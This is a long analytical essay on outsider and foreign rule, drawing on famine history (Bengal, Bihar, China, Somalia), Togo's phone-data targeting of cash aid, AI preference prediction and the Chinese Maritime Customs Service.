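Sen became known in this field for a different claim, that Bengal had enough food. He calculated that at least 11 per cent more food was available in 1943 than in 1941, when there was no famine. He argued that the wartime boom raised some people's incomes and the price of rice, that speculation kept rice off the market, and that labourers starved because they could no longer afford it.

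Ó Gráda thinks the shortage was real, partly because the government searched for hoarded rice and found little. In June and August 1943, officials and volunteers searched villages, warehouses and houses. In the country districts they found a little over 300,000 tons, less than two weeks' supply for a province that normally grew about 9 million tons a year, and most of this was people's ordinary stocks. Calcutta had enough for about a month. The authorities prosecuted 622 people for hoarding or profiteering in July, but only 43 of the cases concerned rice. Prices also fell less after the famine than Ó Gráda would expect if speculators had been releasing large hoards.

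Peter Bowbrick, an agricultural economist who has criticised Sen since the 1980s, is much harsher in *Toxic famine research and how it suppresses its critics* (2020). He argues that the harvest figures could be wrong by 50 per cent in either direction, which would make an 11 per cent difference meaningless. He also calculates that if redistribution alone had caused the famine, some groups must have eaten between two and six times as much as usual, which is hard to believe. He says that failing to retract the theory implies fraud. He also says that nobody has tried to answer him, but Sen published replies in the journal *Food Policy* in 1986 and 1987. Sen's general theory allows that a shortage can start a famine, so evidence of a shortage in Bengal refutes his account of that famine but not the theory, which Bowbrick complains no evidence could refute.

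Sen's critics have the better case that Bengal was short of rice. The war cabinet refused to send ships because it believed something close to what Sen later argued, that Bengal had food but people were not getting it. If the shortage was real, Bengal needed imports, and its survival depended even more on people in London who did not answer to it. But a real shortage would also make famine harder and more expensive to stop than Sen suggests.

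### The Famine Codes

British officials had written detailed rules for preventing famines after a commission reported in 1880. According to Besley and Burgess, in *The Political Economy of Government Responsiveness* (2002), these Famine Codes required local administrators to watch for warning signs, such as large falls in food production and rises in food prices. If these signs appeared, administrators had to distribute more food, open relief centres and start public works.

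The codes are awkward for Sen's argument because they came from a foreign government that faced no Indian voters. Besley and Burgess list major famines in 1896–97 and 1899–1900, then no other until 1943. Railways and better weather may explain part of that gap, but it lasted four decades, and the codes probably helped. They were good enough that independent India built its own relief system on them.

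The weakness of the famine codes was that nobody outside the government could make it follow them. The authorities never formally declared a famine in Bengal. Ó Gráda explains that Suhrawardy could not apply the codes because he did not have enough food for the rations they required. Instead he appointed an expert to devise a gruel with as little rice as possible. A rulebook can pass on a good deal of skill from one generation of officials to the next, but whether they use it in a bad year depends on the consequences they face for ignoring it.

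### India after 1947 and the dispute over Bihar

According to *Hungry Nation*, a history of food in modern India, Congress politicians, Communists and sympathetic Britons came to agree after the Bengal famine of 1943 that only a free national government would have enough public confidence to prevent famine. India has had severe crop failures since independence, including in 1968, 1973, 1979 and 1987, but Sen says that none of these led to a substantial famine.

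Bihar, in northern India, is a possible exception. The rains failed there in 1966, and nine of the state's seventeen districts produced less than half their normal crop. *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention* (Myhrvold-Hanssen, 2003) argues that this led to a famine by Sen's own criteria. One survey found that people's average intake fell from 2,200 calories a day to nearly 1,200. Another found an average of 1,450 in the worst-hit areas, where labourers ate much less than people who farmed their own land.

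The registered death rate in Bihar was 13.9 per thousand in 1967, compared with about 10 in a normal year. That difference would mean nearly 200,000 extra deaths in a state of about 50 million people, but the figure isn't reliable. India's true death rate in the 1960s was probably closer to 20 per thousand, so officials were missing a large share of deaths even in good years, and they may have counted more carefully during the crisis. Still, the calorie surveys also suggest that deaths rose, and Myhrvold-Hanssen quotes the economist Jean Drèze, Sen's frequent co-author, as finding very little evidence to support the self-congratulation that followed.

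Elections seem to have made some difference. The Congress party, which had governed Bihar since independence, lost its majority there in February 1967, and the coalition that replaced it declared a famine on 20 April. Congress also lost several other states in February, so the drought was not the only reason for its defeat in Bihar. India was also importing millions of tonnes of American wheat, which Bengal's government could not do in 1943. Even so, on the worst reading of the figures, Bihar had a small fraction of the deaths in Bengal, which had a similar population.

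So Sen's claim that democracies never have famines is probably too strong, at least if "famine" means what he takes it to mean elsewhere. The claim that elections make famines rarer and smaller fits Bihar better, though we cannot separate the effect of elections from that of American wheat by looking at a single drought.

### Newspapers, elections and relief in Indian states

Besley and Burgess had more to work with. They compared India's sixteen major states from 1958 to 1992 and asked which state governments did most when something went wrong. They measured need by food grain production per head and by flood damage to crops. They measured the response by the amount of food the state distributed and by its spending on disaster relief. Their basic equation, in simplified form, is:

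Response = state effect + year effect + a × shock + b × newspapers + c × (shock × newspapers)

The state effect allows for lasting differences between states, such as Kerala distributing a lot of food every year. The year effect allows for events that hit all of India at once. The key number, *c*, measures whether the same shock gets a bigger response in states where people buy more newspapers.

States with higher newspaper circulation distributed more extra food when production fell. When food production fell by 10 per cent, a state with median circulation distributed about 1 per cent more food, while a state at the 75th percentile distributed 2.28 per cent more. Both increases were small. In general, 1 per cent more circulation was associated with 2.4 per cent more food distribution and 5.5 per cent more disaster relief.

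Newspapers in regional languages accounted for the result, while circulation of English and Hindi papers made no significant difference. We would expect this pattern if local voters were using local news to judge their government, and it makes newspaper sales less likely to have been just a sign of a more developed state. When Besley and Burgess used newspaper ownership to predict circulation, on the theory that people trust papers less when political parties own them, the effect of newspapers became larger.

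States with higher turnout at the previous election also responded more to both kinds of shock, as did states where the main parties were closer in strength. Food distribution was about 15 per cent higher in election years and the years just before them. Surprisingly, richer states responded no more than poorer ones.

The study measures relief, not deaths. All sixteen states held elections, so it compares stronger and weaker accountability and includes no state without it. It still comes closer than the famine accounts to showing both of Sen's mechanisms at work.

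Besley and Burgess also give a model of why this happens, and it has a blunt implication for rulers whom nobody can remove. Some politicians in the model are altruists who always help as much as they can, and some are selfish and never help. The rest are opportunists, who help if it improves their chances of re-election. An opportunist chooses the effort *e* that maximises:

*P*(*e*) × *Ω* − *e*

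*P* is the chance of winning the next election and *Ω* is the value of staying in office. The opportunist increases effort until the burden of a little more equals the gain in the expected value of office. If the incumbent is certain to win whatever happens, *P* is always 1, so effort gains nothing and the best choice is to make none.

An outsider whom the governed cannot remove is in the same position as that incumbent. In the model, outsiders can govern well only if they are altruists. In reality an outsider may also want to please superiors or voters at home, and Mill argued that those people may want something quite different from what the governed need.

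### Elected governments that let people starve

Elections protect people only when the government needs their votes, or the votes of others who care about them. Sudan had competitive elections and a free press in the late 1980s, but the south still had a severe famine from 1986 to 1989. Myhrvold-Hanssen notes that southerners had too few seats in the National Assembly and that the press largely ignored them. Much like a foreign government, the elected government in Khartoum did not depend heavily on southerners' votes.

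Sen accepts that democracy works less well for minorities that the majority feels no sympathy for, and gives Kashmir as an example. Famine victims are nearly always a minority, so his argument depends on newspapers and politicians making other voters angry on their behalf.

Elected governments have also handled food crises badly where there was no such clear division. In Malawi, the government sold the grain reserve before the hunger of early 2002, which killed at least several hundred people and perhaps a few thousand. In Niger in 2005, the elected president, Mamadou Tandja, dismissed reports of famine as false propaganda while aid agencies were treating large numbers of starving children. A defender of Sen could reply that Malawi and Niger were weak democracies, or that these were food crises, not famines. Daniel lists Malawi as "borderline democratic" and thinks it averted famine in 2002–03.

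Such replies can protect the claim from any evidence. Daniel suspects this has already happened, and notes that Sen's book *Development as Freedom* gives Robert Mugabe's Zimbabwe as an example of a functioning democracy. He also points to Kenya, which he says had avoided famine since independence though it had not been a democracy for much of that time. Daniel instead argues that a government has no excuse for a famine if it cares about its people and controls its territory. On this view, elections are one way to make a government care, and perhaps the most dependable, but a few governments have cared without being elected.

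Independent India has been much worse at dealing with ordinary hunger. Myhrvold-Hanssen wrote in 2003 that 53 per cent of children under five were malnourished. The New York Review of Books describes India's attitude to mass malnutrition as "hardy indifference". Sen's explanation is that famine is easy to understand and produces immediate sympathy, whereas chronic hunger is constant and has complicated causes. Newspapers also have little to report about chronic hunger because it changes so little from day to day.

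### China's missing grain

By the time of China's economic reforms in 1979, life expectancy there was nearly 70 and had risen much more than in India. Someone comparing only average results might well have preferred the Chinese government, even though between 1958 and 1961 it had presided over the largest famine on record. Estimates of the deaths start at 16.5 million. Sen puts them close to 30 million, and the historian Frank Dikötter later estimated at least 45 million.

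Mao Zedong's government was Chinese and had come to power with peasant support, and its local officials lived among the people they governed. According to Sen, those officials competed for credit in Beijing by reporting excellent harvests, and as the famine approached its peak the leaders believed they had 100 million tonnes more grain than they did. So the knowledge premise is wrong if it means that native rulers will know what is going on. The villagers knew, and many officials must have known, but they had strong reasons not to tell anyone above them.

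In 1962 Mao told 7,000 party officials that without democracy the leaders could not understand what was happening below. Sen remarks that Mao was thinking only of information and ignored the need for pressure on the leaders. But Mao did hear some bad news. His defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the policy in 1959 and lost his post for it. The government continued with much the same policies for three years, with no opposition party or independent newspaper to make it stop. Better harvest figures might have saved many lives in 1959, but only if Mao had been willing to admit what they meant.

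### Somalia's warnings

In Somalia in 2010–11, the people who could have prevented a famine had good information but were slow to use it. The country had no effective national government. An armed Islamist group, al-Shabaab, controlled much of the south, and relief depended largely on foreign governments and United Nations agencies. These governments and agencies did not rule Somalia, but their decisions affected who would eat, and Somalis could not remove them.

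The United States set up the Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET), a forecasting service, in 1985 after famines in Ethiopia and Sudan. In August 2010, its analysts began to warn of a worsening food crisis in the region. In March 2011, they warned that parts of Somalia could face famine if the spring rains failed, and the rains did fail. The United Nations declared a famine in two areas of southern Somalia on 20 July 2011, eleven months after the first warnings. Donors sharply increased their funding only after that declaration.

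The epidemiologists Francesco Checchi and Courtland Robinson estimated in 2013 that the crisis caused about 258,000 deaths between October 2010 and April 2012, including those of about 133,000 children under five.

Al-Shabaab bears much of the blame, because it had driven out aid agencies and continued to obstruct them. Donors also had reason to hesitate, because American law made it a crime to give al-Shabaab material support, and agencies feared prosecution if their food reached the group. Aid officials could get into serious trouble at home if aid went astray, but Somalis had no way to punish them for sending it too late. The British government was in a similar but more extreme position during the Bengal famine of 1943, and it had far worse forecasts.

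When drought threatened Somalia with famine again in 2017 and 2022, donors acted sooner than they had in 2011, and neither drought led to a declared famine. Embarrassment over 2011 probably helped. This shows that outsiders can learn from a failure without any vote by the governed, though in this case they did so only after a quarter of a million people had died.

### Forecasts that depend on the outsider

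FEWS NET stopped work in January 2025, when the Trump administration froze American foreign aid, and its website went offline. It began publishing again in the middle of that year. The people whose harvests it monitored had no say in either decision. In the months between, the governments and agencies that relied on the service could easily have missed a developing drought.

Machine learning may make such forecasts cheaper and earlier. Ananth Balashankar, Lakshminarayanan Subramanian and Samuel Fraiberger trained a system on 11.2 million news articles about food-insecure countries (*Predicting food crises using news streams*, 2023). The system searched the articles for early signs of food crises, and using these signs improved district-level predictions in 21 countries up to a year ahead.

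The system still depended on journalists. In Bengal in early 1943, its sources would have included many articles about greedy hoarders, and in China in 1959 they would have included reports of record harvests. Satellites and market prices could correct some of these errors, so a modern outsider would depend less on a free press for facts than any government Sen studied. But Somalia's donors already had the facts, and a forecast a few months earlier would have given them more time to act but no stronger reason to do so.

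### How far the argument applies to foreign rule

Sen's evidence supports accountability, and it supports self-government only to the extent that foreign rulers are unaccountable, which they usually are. In *Illusions of empire*, Sen (2021) points out that Britain, which ruled India in 1943, was a leading democracy with a famously free press but denied its Indian subjects both. He thinks this was no accident, because free newspapers and elections would have made them hard to control.

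A foreign administration could in principle avoid the problem by letting the people it governs question, punish and dismiss it. But if they really could dismiss it, it would be more like a contractor and no longer an outsider in the sense used here.

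## Togo's cash payments: machine learning as a substitute for local knowledge

In 2020 Togo's government wanted to pay cash to poor people during the pandemic but had no list of who they were. Foreign researchers and a charity helped it find them with satellite images and phone records. These foreigners supplied facts about Togo that its own government lacked, although Mill thought that natives know their own country almost by instinct. The government kept control of the programme and used the foreigners roughly as contractors, so this was not foreign rule.

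### How Novissi chose its recipients

Togo is a small West African country of roughly 8 million people, more than half of whom live below the international poverty line. In April 2020, after lockdowns had stopped many people from working, the government launched a cash payment program called Novissi ("solidarity" in Ewé). It began with informal workers around the capital, Lomé, such as hairdressers and taxi drivers. They registered by phone, and the government checked their occupations in the voter register and sent the money to their phones. About 510,000 people received payments.

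The government then wanted to reach the rural poor. The last census, in 2011, had not recorded wealth, and later surveys had covered only a small fraction of households. In *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022) describe the method they developed for the government and its partner, the charity GiveDirectly. The government set the policy, which was to pay people in the 100 poorest of Togo's 397 cantons, the country's smallest administrative areas, giving priority to the poorest people there.

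To find the poorest cantons, the researchers used estimates of wealth for every 2.4-kilometre square in the country. These came from a model trained on satellite images and on household surveys from neighbouring countries. To find the poorest people, the researchers worked in three steps:

1. They surveyed a sample. In September 2020, interviewers phoned people who seemed to live in the eligible cantons and asked about their families and possessions. The researchers used 8,915 of these interviews to estimate how much each person consumed per day.
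2. They trained a model. They matched each interview to the person's phone records and calculated hundreds of measures, such as how often the person called at night, how far they travelled and how much mobile money they held. The model picked out the patterns that went with poverty.
3. They ranked everyone else. The model estimated the consumption of every subscriber on Togo's two phone networks, and the programme paid those with the lowest estimates who had registered. It had enough money for 29 per cent of the people who registered in the eligible cantons.

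The phone records contained the time, place and recipient of each call, but not what anyone said. According to *Access to Cash*, an account from data.org, more than 140,000 people received $10 million through GiveDirectly.

### How many poor people the method missed

Aiken and colleagues measured the share of the poorest 29 per cent whom each method leaves out (its exclusion error), for both the rural programme and a hypothetical national one. The last three methods in the table need a full register of households, which Togo did not have.

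| Method | Rural programme | Imaginary national programme |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phone records and machine learning | 53% | 50% |
| Everyone in the poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 61% | 55% |
| Everyone in the poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| People who spent least on calls and texts | 68% | 60% |
| Informal workers, as in Lomé | 78% | 76% |
| Farm workers | 59% | 48% |
| Index of household possessions | 70% | 46% |
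| Ten-question poverty score | no data | 40% |
| Proxy means test | no data | 37% |

A proxy means test predicts a household's consumption from facts that an official can check, such as its size and possessions.

The phone method made 4 to 21 per cent fewer exclusion errors than choosing whole areas (the larger figure is a fall from 67 to 53 per cent), which made it the best option the government had considered. It made 9 to 35 per cent more exclusion errors than the methods that need a register, and it still missed more than half of the people it was meant to find. In the national simulation, simply paying farm workers did slightly better than the phone method.

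The rural figures are also less reliable than they look. The researchers could not measure consumption over the phone, so they tested the model against their own estimates from the interviews, and estimates of that kind capture only about half of the variation in household consumption. Much of the model's success came from location. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.41 with the interview estimates (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), while a model that used only the places where people made calls reached 0.35.

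The programme missed many people before the model ranked anyone. In a survey from 2018–19, 71 per cent of rural men owned a phone but only 33 per cent of rural women did. Households that gave the interviewers no phone number consumed about $1.75 per person a day, compared with $2.56 for those that gave one, so the people missing from the phone records were poorer on average. Only about 40 per cent of voters in the eligible areas tried to register, and more than a quarter of those who tried failed. Among phone users, the researchers found no sign that the model wrongly excluded women more often than men, or any ethnic group more than others, but this finding doesn't cover people without phones.

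The method also depended on interviewing people, and a government would have to repeat the interviews to keep using it. When the researchers tested the method with a model and phone records that were about 18 months old, its precision fell by 10 to 14 per cent, nearly as much as it had gained over choosing whole areas.

### Later evaluations

The payments did some good. *Mobile Phone Data Compared to Household Surveys*, by J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials, summarises an experiment with 49,083 eligible people. The researchers paid 27,673 of them right away and the rest after the experiment. In phone interviews in May 2021, those who had been paid reported slightly better food security (by about 0.06 standard deviations) and mental health (by about 0.07) than those still waiting.

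The researchers then tried to detect the same benefits from phone records alone. A model trained on data from before the programme showed no meaningful effect on any measure of welfare. A government that relied on it would have concluded that the payments had achieved nothing. J-PAL suggests that the payments may have been too small for their effects to show up, and that changes in a person's life are harder to detect than long-standing poverty.

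Aiken, Blumenstock and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Well-Being with Mobile Phone Data*, found a similar limit when they tested the method in Afghanistan, Côte d'Ivoire, Malawi and Togo. Their predictions of household wealth had correlations of 0.20 to 0.59 with survey answers, with the highest in Togo. The correlations were only 0.04 to 0.17 for food security and 0.01 to 0.23 for mental health. Wealth probably leaves more traces in phone records than a bad month does because it builds up over years and affects many habits. But an official who wants to prevent hunger needs to know which households are having a bad month, and forecasts of food crises for whole districts do not identify them.

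Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection*, compared the phone method with asking local people. In each of 180 neighbourhoods in southern Bangladesh, they asked 12 to 25 residents "from all walks of life" to meet and agree on the poorest fifth of households. The phone method identified poor households, as measured by consumption, more accurately than these meetings did, and a proxy means test was much more accurate than either. Because the phone method is also cheap, the researchers estimate that it would be the best choice for up to 30 per cent of countries' social assistance programmes, mainly those with small budgets and many households to check.

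This counts against the view that neighbours always know best, but the meetings also chose widows and widowers more often than the other methods did. The residents may have thought that a widow needed help more than a couple with the same consumption, or they may have guessed wrongly about who was poor. *AllotNet* (2026), a paper on allocating humanitarian aid, says this kind of selection "trades accuracy for legitimacy". That description depends on consumption being the right measure of need, which the residents may not have accepted.

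### Three kinds of local knowledge

The knowledge premise covers recordable facts, such as a household's consumption, and wishes, such as whether a villager would rather have cash or a clinic. It also covers joint judgements, which people reach only by arguing and deciding together, such as whether a widow should come before a poorer couple.

Machine learning has made the most progress with facts that can be recorded. Even there, the evidence from Togo shows that it can replace only some local knowledge cheaply and quickly. But these methods will probably improve. A foreign administration with good phone records and regular surveys could already know more about rural incomes than some native governments do. Ignorance of such facts is therefore a poor basis for a permanent case against foreign administration.

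The phone records used to list the poorest villagers could also serve other purposes, such as listing a protest leader's friends, because they show where people go and whom they call. Aiken and colleagues warned in 2022 that others can often work out whose records are whose even after researchers remove the phone numbers.

### Hayek on dispersed knowledge

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek replied to economists who thought that a planning board could set prices and production targets. He argued that no central authority could gather the facts it would need to run an economy, because they are scattered among millions of people. One person knows that a truck will travel half empty, and another has spare stock that could fill a gap in supplies. Such facts change quickly and are often hard to put into words, so Hayek concluded that the people who have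 them should make the decisions.

Hayek's argument is about how far decision-makers are from the facts, not their nationality. A minister in Lomé may know little more about a farm in northern Togo than a researcher in California does. Hayek's argument would count against a native government that tried to plan everything, but a foreign one could meet it by leaving most decisions to markets and villages. It therefore supports self-government only where foreigners try to make central decisions about things that local people would otherwise decide.

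Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that AI could remove much of the obstacle Hayek described. They expect it to turn knowledge in people's heads into data that a central office can copy, and to let that office handle far more information at once. An early example is the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies, whose headquarters used a computer system in the 1980s to tell each shop when to mix dough and hand out free samples.

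Their argument uses a model of a company with a headquarters and local managers. As long as only the managers can hold local knowledge, the company does better if they also control their own shops, because control gives them a reason to learn about their customers. Once the knowledge can move, central control produces more whenever

*λ* > (*N* ÷ *K*) × (1 + *α* × (*N* + 1) ÷ (*N* − 1))

*N* is the number of managers, and *K* is the number of shops whose information headquarters can handle. *λ* is how many times as much a manager's effort adds when headquarters coordinates the shops, and *α* is the share of that effort's value that a manager could get alone. With ten managers and an *α* of 0.2, if headquarters can handle only five shops, coordination has to make effort about 2.5 times as valuable before central control is sure to do better. If AI lets headquarters handle all ten, 1.24 times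 is enough.

If this applied to government, it would weaken the knowledge premise, but the model leaves out much of what matters under foreign rule. In the model, managers and headquarters agree at the start on who will own what and then divide the gains, whereas a people under foreign rule has usually agreed to nothing, and the ruler can keep the gains. Central control could then produce more in total and still leave the governed worse off.

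By moving knowledge to the centre, AI may also weaken a foreign ruler's reasons to serve the people it governs. A manager who knows things that headquarters does not can bargain, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect people to lose bargaining power as control becomes more concentrated. Villagers have sometimes had similar protection, because a government that needs their cooperation to find out what they grow has some reason not to antagonise them. If satellites can measure the harvest, the government needs their cooperation less and has less reason to avoid antagonising them.

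### Replies to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig

Some of Hayek's defenders would deny that local knowledge can be transferred at all. Hayek wrote that the kind he had in mind "cannot enter into statistics". The economist Daron Acemoglu, in Khaleej Times' *Would AI-enabled communism work*, takes this to imply that not even an all-powerful language model could cope with it. Togo is some evidence against this strong claim, since phone records turned a small part of what neighbours know into numbers. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig themselves accept a weaker version, that AI does worse with rare situations, signals that a person on the spot has to see or hear, and unusual preferences. They expect these exceptions to shrink as AI improves.

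The economist Avi Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that knowledge can also move from the centre to local people. Managers at a restaurant chain's headquarters know a lot about marketing and supplies that its local owners do not. With powerful AI, an owner could forecast demand or manage stock without headquarters, and might not need the chain.

This reply damages the objection from competence more than Hayek's argument does. An empire once had engineers, statisticians and trained administrators that a small country could not match. If AI gives a small country much of that skill, the outsider's advantage shrinks and the country's own government improves. Novissi was a modest example, because a poor country used advanced methods without giving up control of its policy. But the skill came from foreign universities, and the phone records were stored on university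 servers under rules approved by a committee at Berkeley. Goldfarb assumes many people will have access to powerful AI, and he admits that this depends on competition and regulation. A country that can use such systems only with a foreign company's permission gains skill but also becomes dependent on that company.

### Predicting what people want

A government can ask people what they want, and pollsters have done so scientifically since the 1930s. AI might also predict answers to questions that nobody has asked. Park and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave each transcript to a language model, which then answered survey questions as that person. On a standard social survey, the model matched people's answers 85 per cent as well as they matched their own answers when they retook it two weeks later.

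A larger set of tests was less encouraging. In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (2025), Peng, Toubia and colleagues built models of individual Americans from their answers to earlier surveys, then compared each model's answers with the person's own in 19 new studies. The correlation was only about 0.2 on average. The models did better for people with more education and higher incomes, which is a bad sign for using them to govern the poor.

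Both tests used Americans, so neither is good evidence about a farmer in Togo. Most evidence about other countries concerns whole populations. Durmus and colleagues (2023) compared a language model's answers with surveys from many countries and found that the answers were closest to opinion in the United States and in some European and South American countries. When they asked the model to answer as someone from a particular country, its answers moved towards that country's but sometimes relied on stereotypes. Newer models may do better. A foreign administration could also interview thousands of residents, as Park and colleagues did, but then much of its knowledge would come from asking people rather than from AI.

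### Why a predicted wish is not a decision

If the predictions became very accurate, an outsider might claim to give people whatever they would have voted for, without holding a vote. Isaac Asimov imagined something close to this in his 1955 story *Franchise*, in which a computer interviews a single voter and works out who should run the country.

Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, argue that such systems should guide people's decisions and never make binding ones. In their view, the people have no single will to be measured, and what they seem to want depends partly on how someone asks them and combines their answers. A three-choice poll and an open discussion can produce different results, and both may be reasonable. They therefore compare the output of these systems to a compass, which helps people find their way but does not choose the route.

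A simpler objection would hold even if the people had one clear will. A bank that correctly predicts that a customer would accept a loan is still not allowed to sign for her. Her signature shows what she wants, but it also gives the bank permission, and until she signs she can refuse for any reason or none. In the same way, a vote gives a government authority it did not have before, and a later vote can take it away, while correctly predicting a vote cannot give or remove that authority.

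Doctors treat an unconscious patient in the way they think she would want because they cannot ask her, and she can overrule them when she wakes up. That practice does not excuse an outsider who could hold a vote but chooses to rely on prediction instead. Togo's government had a better excuse for using prediction in Novissi, since it was trying to pay people quickly in an emergency.

Instrumentalists have a reason to keep real votes, even if they think a correct prediction would serve people just as well by producing the same policy. The only way to check a prediction of what people want is to ask them. Togo's model lost much of its advantage in about 18 months, and people's political wishes might change faster than their use of phones. An outsider who stopped holding votes would soon have less evidence that its predictions were right, and the people would have no way to correct its mistakes.

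### Judgements that people make together

Joint judgements are the hardest to predict, because they may not exist until people have argued. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a group, let its members study and discuss a question, and then survey them again, because people often change their minds when they hear facts and reasons from others. One could train a model to predict the second set of answers, and Revel and Pénigaud note that some researchers have already proposed simulating citizens' assemblies. But if a discussion could reasonably end in several ways, a simulation would produce only one of them, and the people would then live under a conclusion that none of them had reached.

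Novissi depended on several judgements of this kind. The government chose 100 cantons because it wanted to focus on the poorest places without favouring particular regions too heavily. It also paid women slightly more than men. Both depend on what Togolese people think they owe one another, so satellite images could not have shown whether the choices were right.

A native government will not necessarily make such choices well. Officials in Lomé can settle them without public discussion, as foreign officials can. The Bangladeshi residents who ranked their neighbours had more say in deciding who was in need, although researchers from foreign universities organised the meetings. The researchers used rules that the Bangladeshi organisation BRAC follows in its own aid programmes.

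## The Chinese Maritime Customs Service: foreign skill in a native government's employment

Togo's government borrowed foreign skill for one programme and kept control of the policy, whereas in China foreigners ran a whole government department for nearly a century. The Chinese Maritime Customs Service, which taxed the country's overseas trade, was "part of the Chinese Government, but it was led by foreigners", according to the historian Richard Horowitz. A people that can hire good foreign administrators has less reason to let foreigners rule it. But whether China really hired the Service's foreign leaders is debatable, and the answer changed over the Service's lifetime.

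### A customs house under foreign inspectors

The Service began as an emergency measure. In September 1853 a rebel society called the Small Swords captured the Chinese city at Shanghai, and the customs house there stopped working. The British, American and French consuls reached an agreement with the local Chinese official, and in mid-1854 inspectors nominated by the consuls began assessing the duties foreign merchants owed.

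China was in a weak position to refuse. Britain had defeated it in the First Opium War, and according to the encyclopedia article *Chinese, Imperial Maritime Customs*, China had lost the power to set its own tariffs in 1842. Treaties held most duties to about 5 per cent. After a second war, which ended in 1860 with British and French troops in Beijing, the foreign inspectorate spread to every port the treaties had opened to foreign trade. The peace terms also gave Britain and France a fifth of the customs revenue each until China had paid them an indemnity, so the victors gained directly from honest collection.

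Even so, the Qing dynasty could dismiss the head of the Service. It had asked the first one, Horatio Nelson Lay, to buy a fleet of steamships in Britain. In 1863 he came back with ships whose commander would take orders only from the emperor, and only if Lay passed them on. Prince Gong, who led the Qing office for foreign affairs (the Zongli Yamen), refused the ships and dismissed Lay. Robert Hart, a 28-year-old from Ulster, replaced him.

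### Hart's forty-five years in charge

Hart ran the Service until 1908. Horowitz's *Robert Hart and the Chinese Maritime Customs Service* describes him as deferential to his overseers at the Zongli Yamen. In a circular, Hart reminded his foreign staff, who came from Britain and many other countries, that theirs was "a Chinese, and not a foreign Service". Most employees were Chinese, but for decades they had little chance of reaching senior posts.

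The Service's official job was only to make sure that merchants paid the right duty. Until 1911 it calculated what they owed, while Chinese officials controlled the money. Its work grew to include maintaining harbours and lighthouses, publishing trade reports, starting a modern postal system and running its own armed force. Its officials also often acted as diplomatic go-betweens.

The Service provided between a third and a half of the Qing central government's revenue, according to the Business History Conference's summary of *Breaking with the Past*, Hans van de Ven's history of the Service. This share somewhat overstates the Service's importance, because the provinces kept much of what they collected in other taxes. Part of the Service's success came from growing trade. *William Nelson Lovatt in Late Qing China* (2023) reports that Shanghai's customs revenue tripled in the first year after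 the Yangtze river opened to foreign trade, which better bookkeeping alone could not have achieved.

The Service's reputation for honesty seems deserved. Good pay made bribes less tempting. In *The Chinese Maritime Customs Remembered*, one former official recalled an official residence on 32 *mou* of land, about two hectares. Hart also watched his staff closely. The University of Vienna's *Legal Order from Disorder* quotes Hans van de Ven comparing Hart's system to a panopticon, a prison in which one guard can see into every cell. In Columbia University Press' *Hans van de Ven on the Chinese Maritime Customs Service*, van de Ven adds that many of the foreigners believed in public service, although some were arrogant towards the Chinese. He also reports that even hostile Chinese historians, who link the Service with imperialism, praise its lack of corruption. These historians have no reason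 to flatter the Service, so their praise is better evidence than the memories of former staff.

The effects may have lasted. Jin (2023), in *Circle of Fortune*, found that businesses and officials in places the Service affected are less open to corruption today. Jin warns that foreign trade could have changed these places in other ways, so a simple comparison with the rest of China would be misleading.

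Hart's officials resembled the trained body that Mill admired in the East India Company, except that a government in Beijing could dismiss their chief.

### Pledges to foreign creditors

That power weakened after China lost a war to Japan in 1895 and borrowed heavily abroad to pay the indemnity, pledging customs revenue as security. Two large loans required China to leave the customs administration unchanged until it had repaid them, which would take decades. In 1898 China also promised Britain that a Briton would head the Service for as long as Britain had the largest share of China's trade. The Qing could still have dismissed Hart, but they could no longer abolish his office or freely choose who held it.

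China lost control of its customs revenue during the revolution of 1911. As provinces broke away from the Qing, Hart's successor, Francis Aglen, began collecting the duties as well as assessing them. He put the revenue in foreign banks, which used it to pay China's foreign debts first. For years the new republic could spend the rest only with the agreement of foreign diplomats in Beijing. When Sun Yat-sen's rival government in Canton demanded a share in 1923 and threatened to take over the customs house there, foreign powers sent warships.

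In January 1927 the Beijing government dismissed Aglen after he refused to collect a new surtax that not all the foreign powers had accepted. It could still remove him, despite protests from foreign diplomats, even though his control of government income on behalf of its creditors made him not much like an employee. The Nationalist government that took power the following year recovered control of the tariff and stopped recruiting foreigners except for specialist work, but it kept a foreigner at the head of the Service. Because it had more freedom to decide, its choice is better evidence than anything from the 1860s that a Chinese government valued foreign skill for its own purposes. However, it was still under pressure because it owed the foreign loans.

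The war with Japan weakened Chinese control again. In 1938 Britain and Japan agreed between themselves where the revenue from Japanese-occupied ports should go. *Cosmopolitan collaboration and wartime collaborationism* (Chang and Kao, 2024) describes continuity between the Service's earlier international cooperation and its staff's wartime collaboration. Staff used to working with several powers could keep a customs house open under almost any authority, which was useful to merchants but less clearly useful to China.

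### Hechter's theory of alien rule

Michael Hechter (2013) argues in *Alien Rule* that foreign rulers gain legitimacy to the degree that they govern effectively and fairly. He considers a government effective if it gives people access to a growing economy and plenty of public goods that suit their culture, and fair if it follows just procedures. His examples include China in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, where the Customs Service is the obvious case of foreigners running part of the state.

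The Service did fairly well by both standards. It provided lighthouses and a steady revenue, and it charged merchants by published rules instead of by bargaining. But legitimacy in Hechter's sense concerns whether people accept their rulers, while the objection from competence concerns whether their rule is justified. People may accept a ruler because they see no hope of removing him. It is also hard to know what most Chinese people thought of the Service, because they never dealt with it directly and nobody asked them.

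Hechter does not claim that good results always win people over. He begins with Spain in 1808, when Napoleon's brother Joseph offered the country an independent judiciary, a free press and the end of feudal privileges. Hechter concludes that the peasants who rose against Joseph preferred poor rule by Spaniards to the promise of better rule by Frenchmen. This does not refute the theory, because Joseph had been king for only a month and had delivered very little. Hechter also admits that foreign rulers' record has often been "lamentable". In his *Conclusion*, he accepts that rulers who come to exploit a country will not gain legitimacy and will eventually meet resistance.

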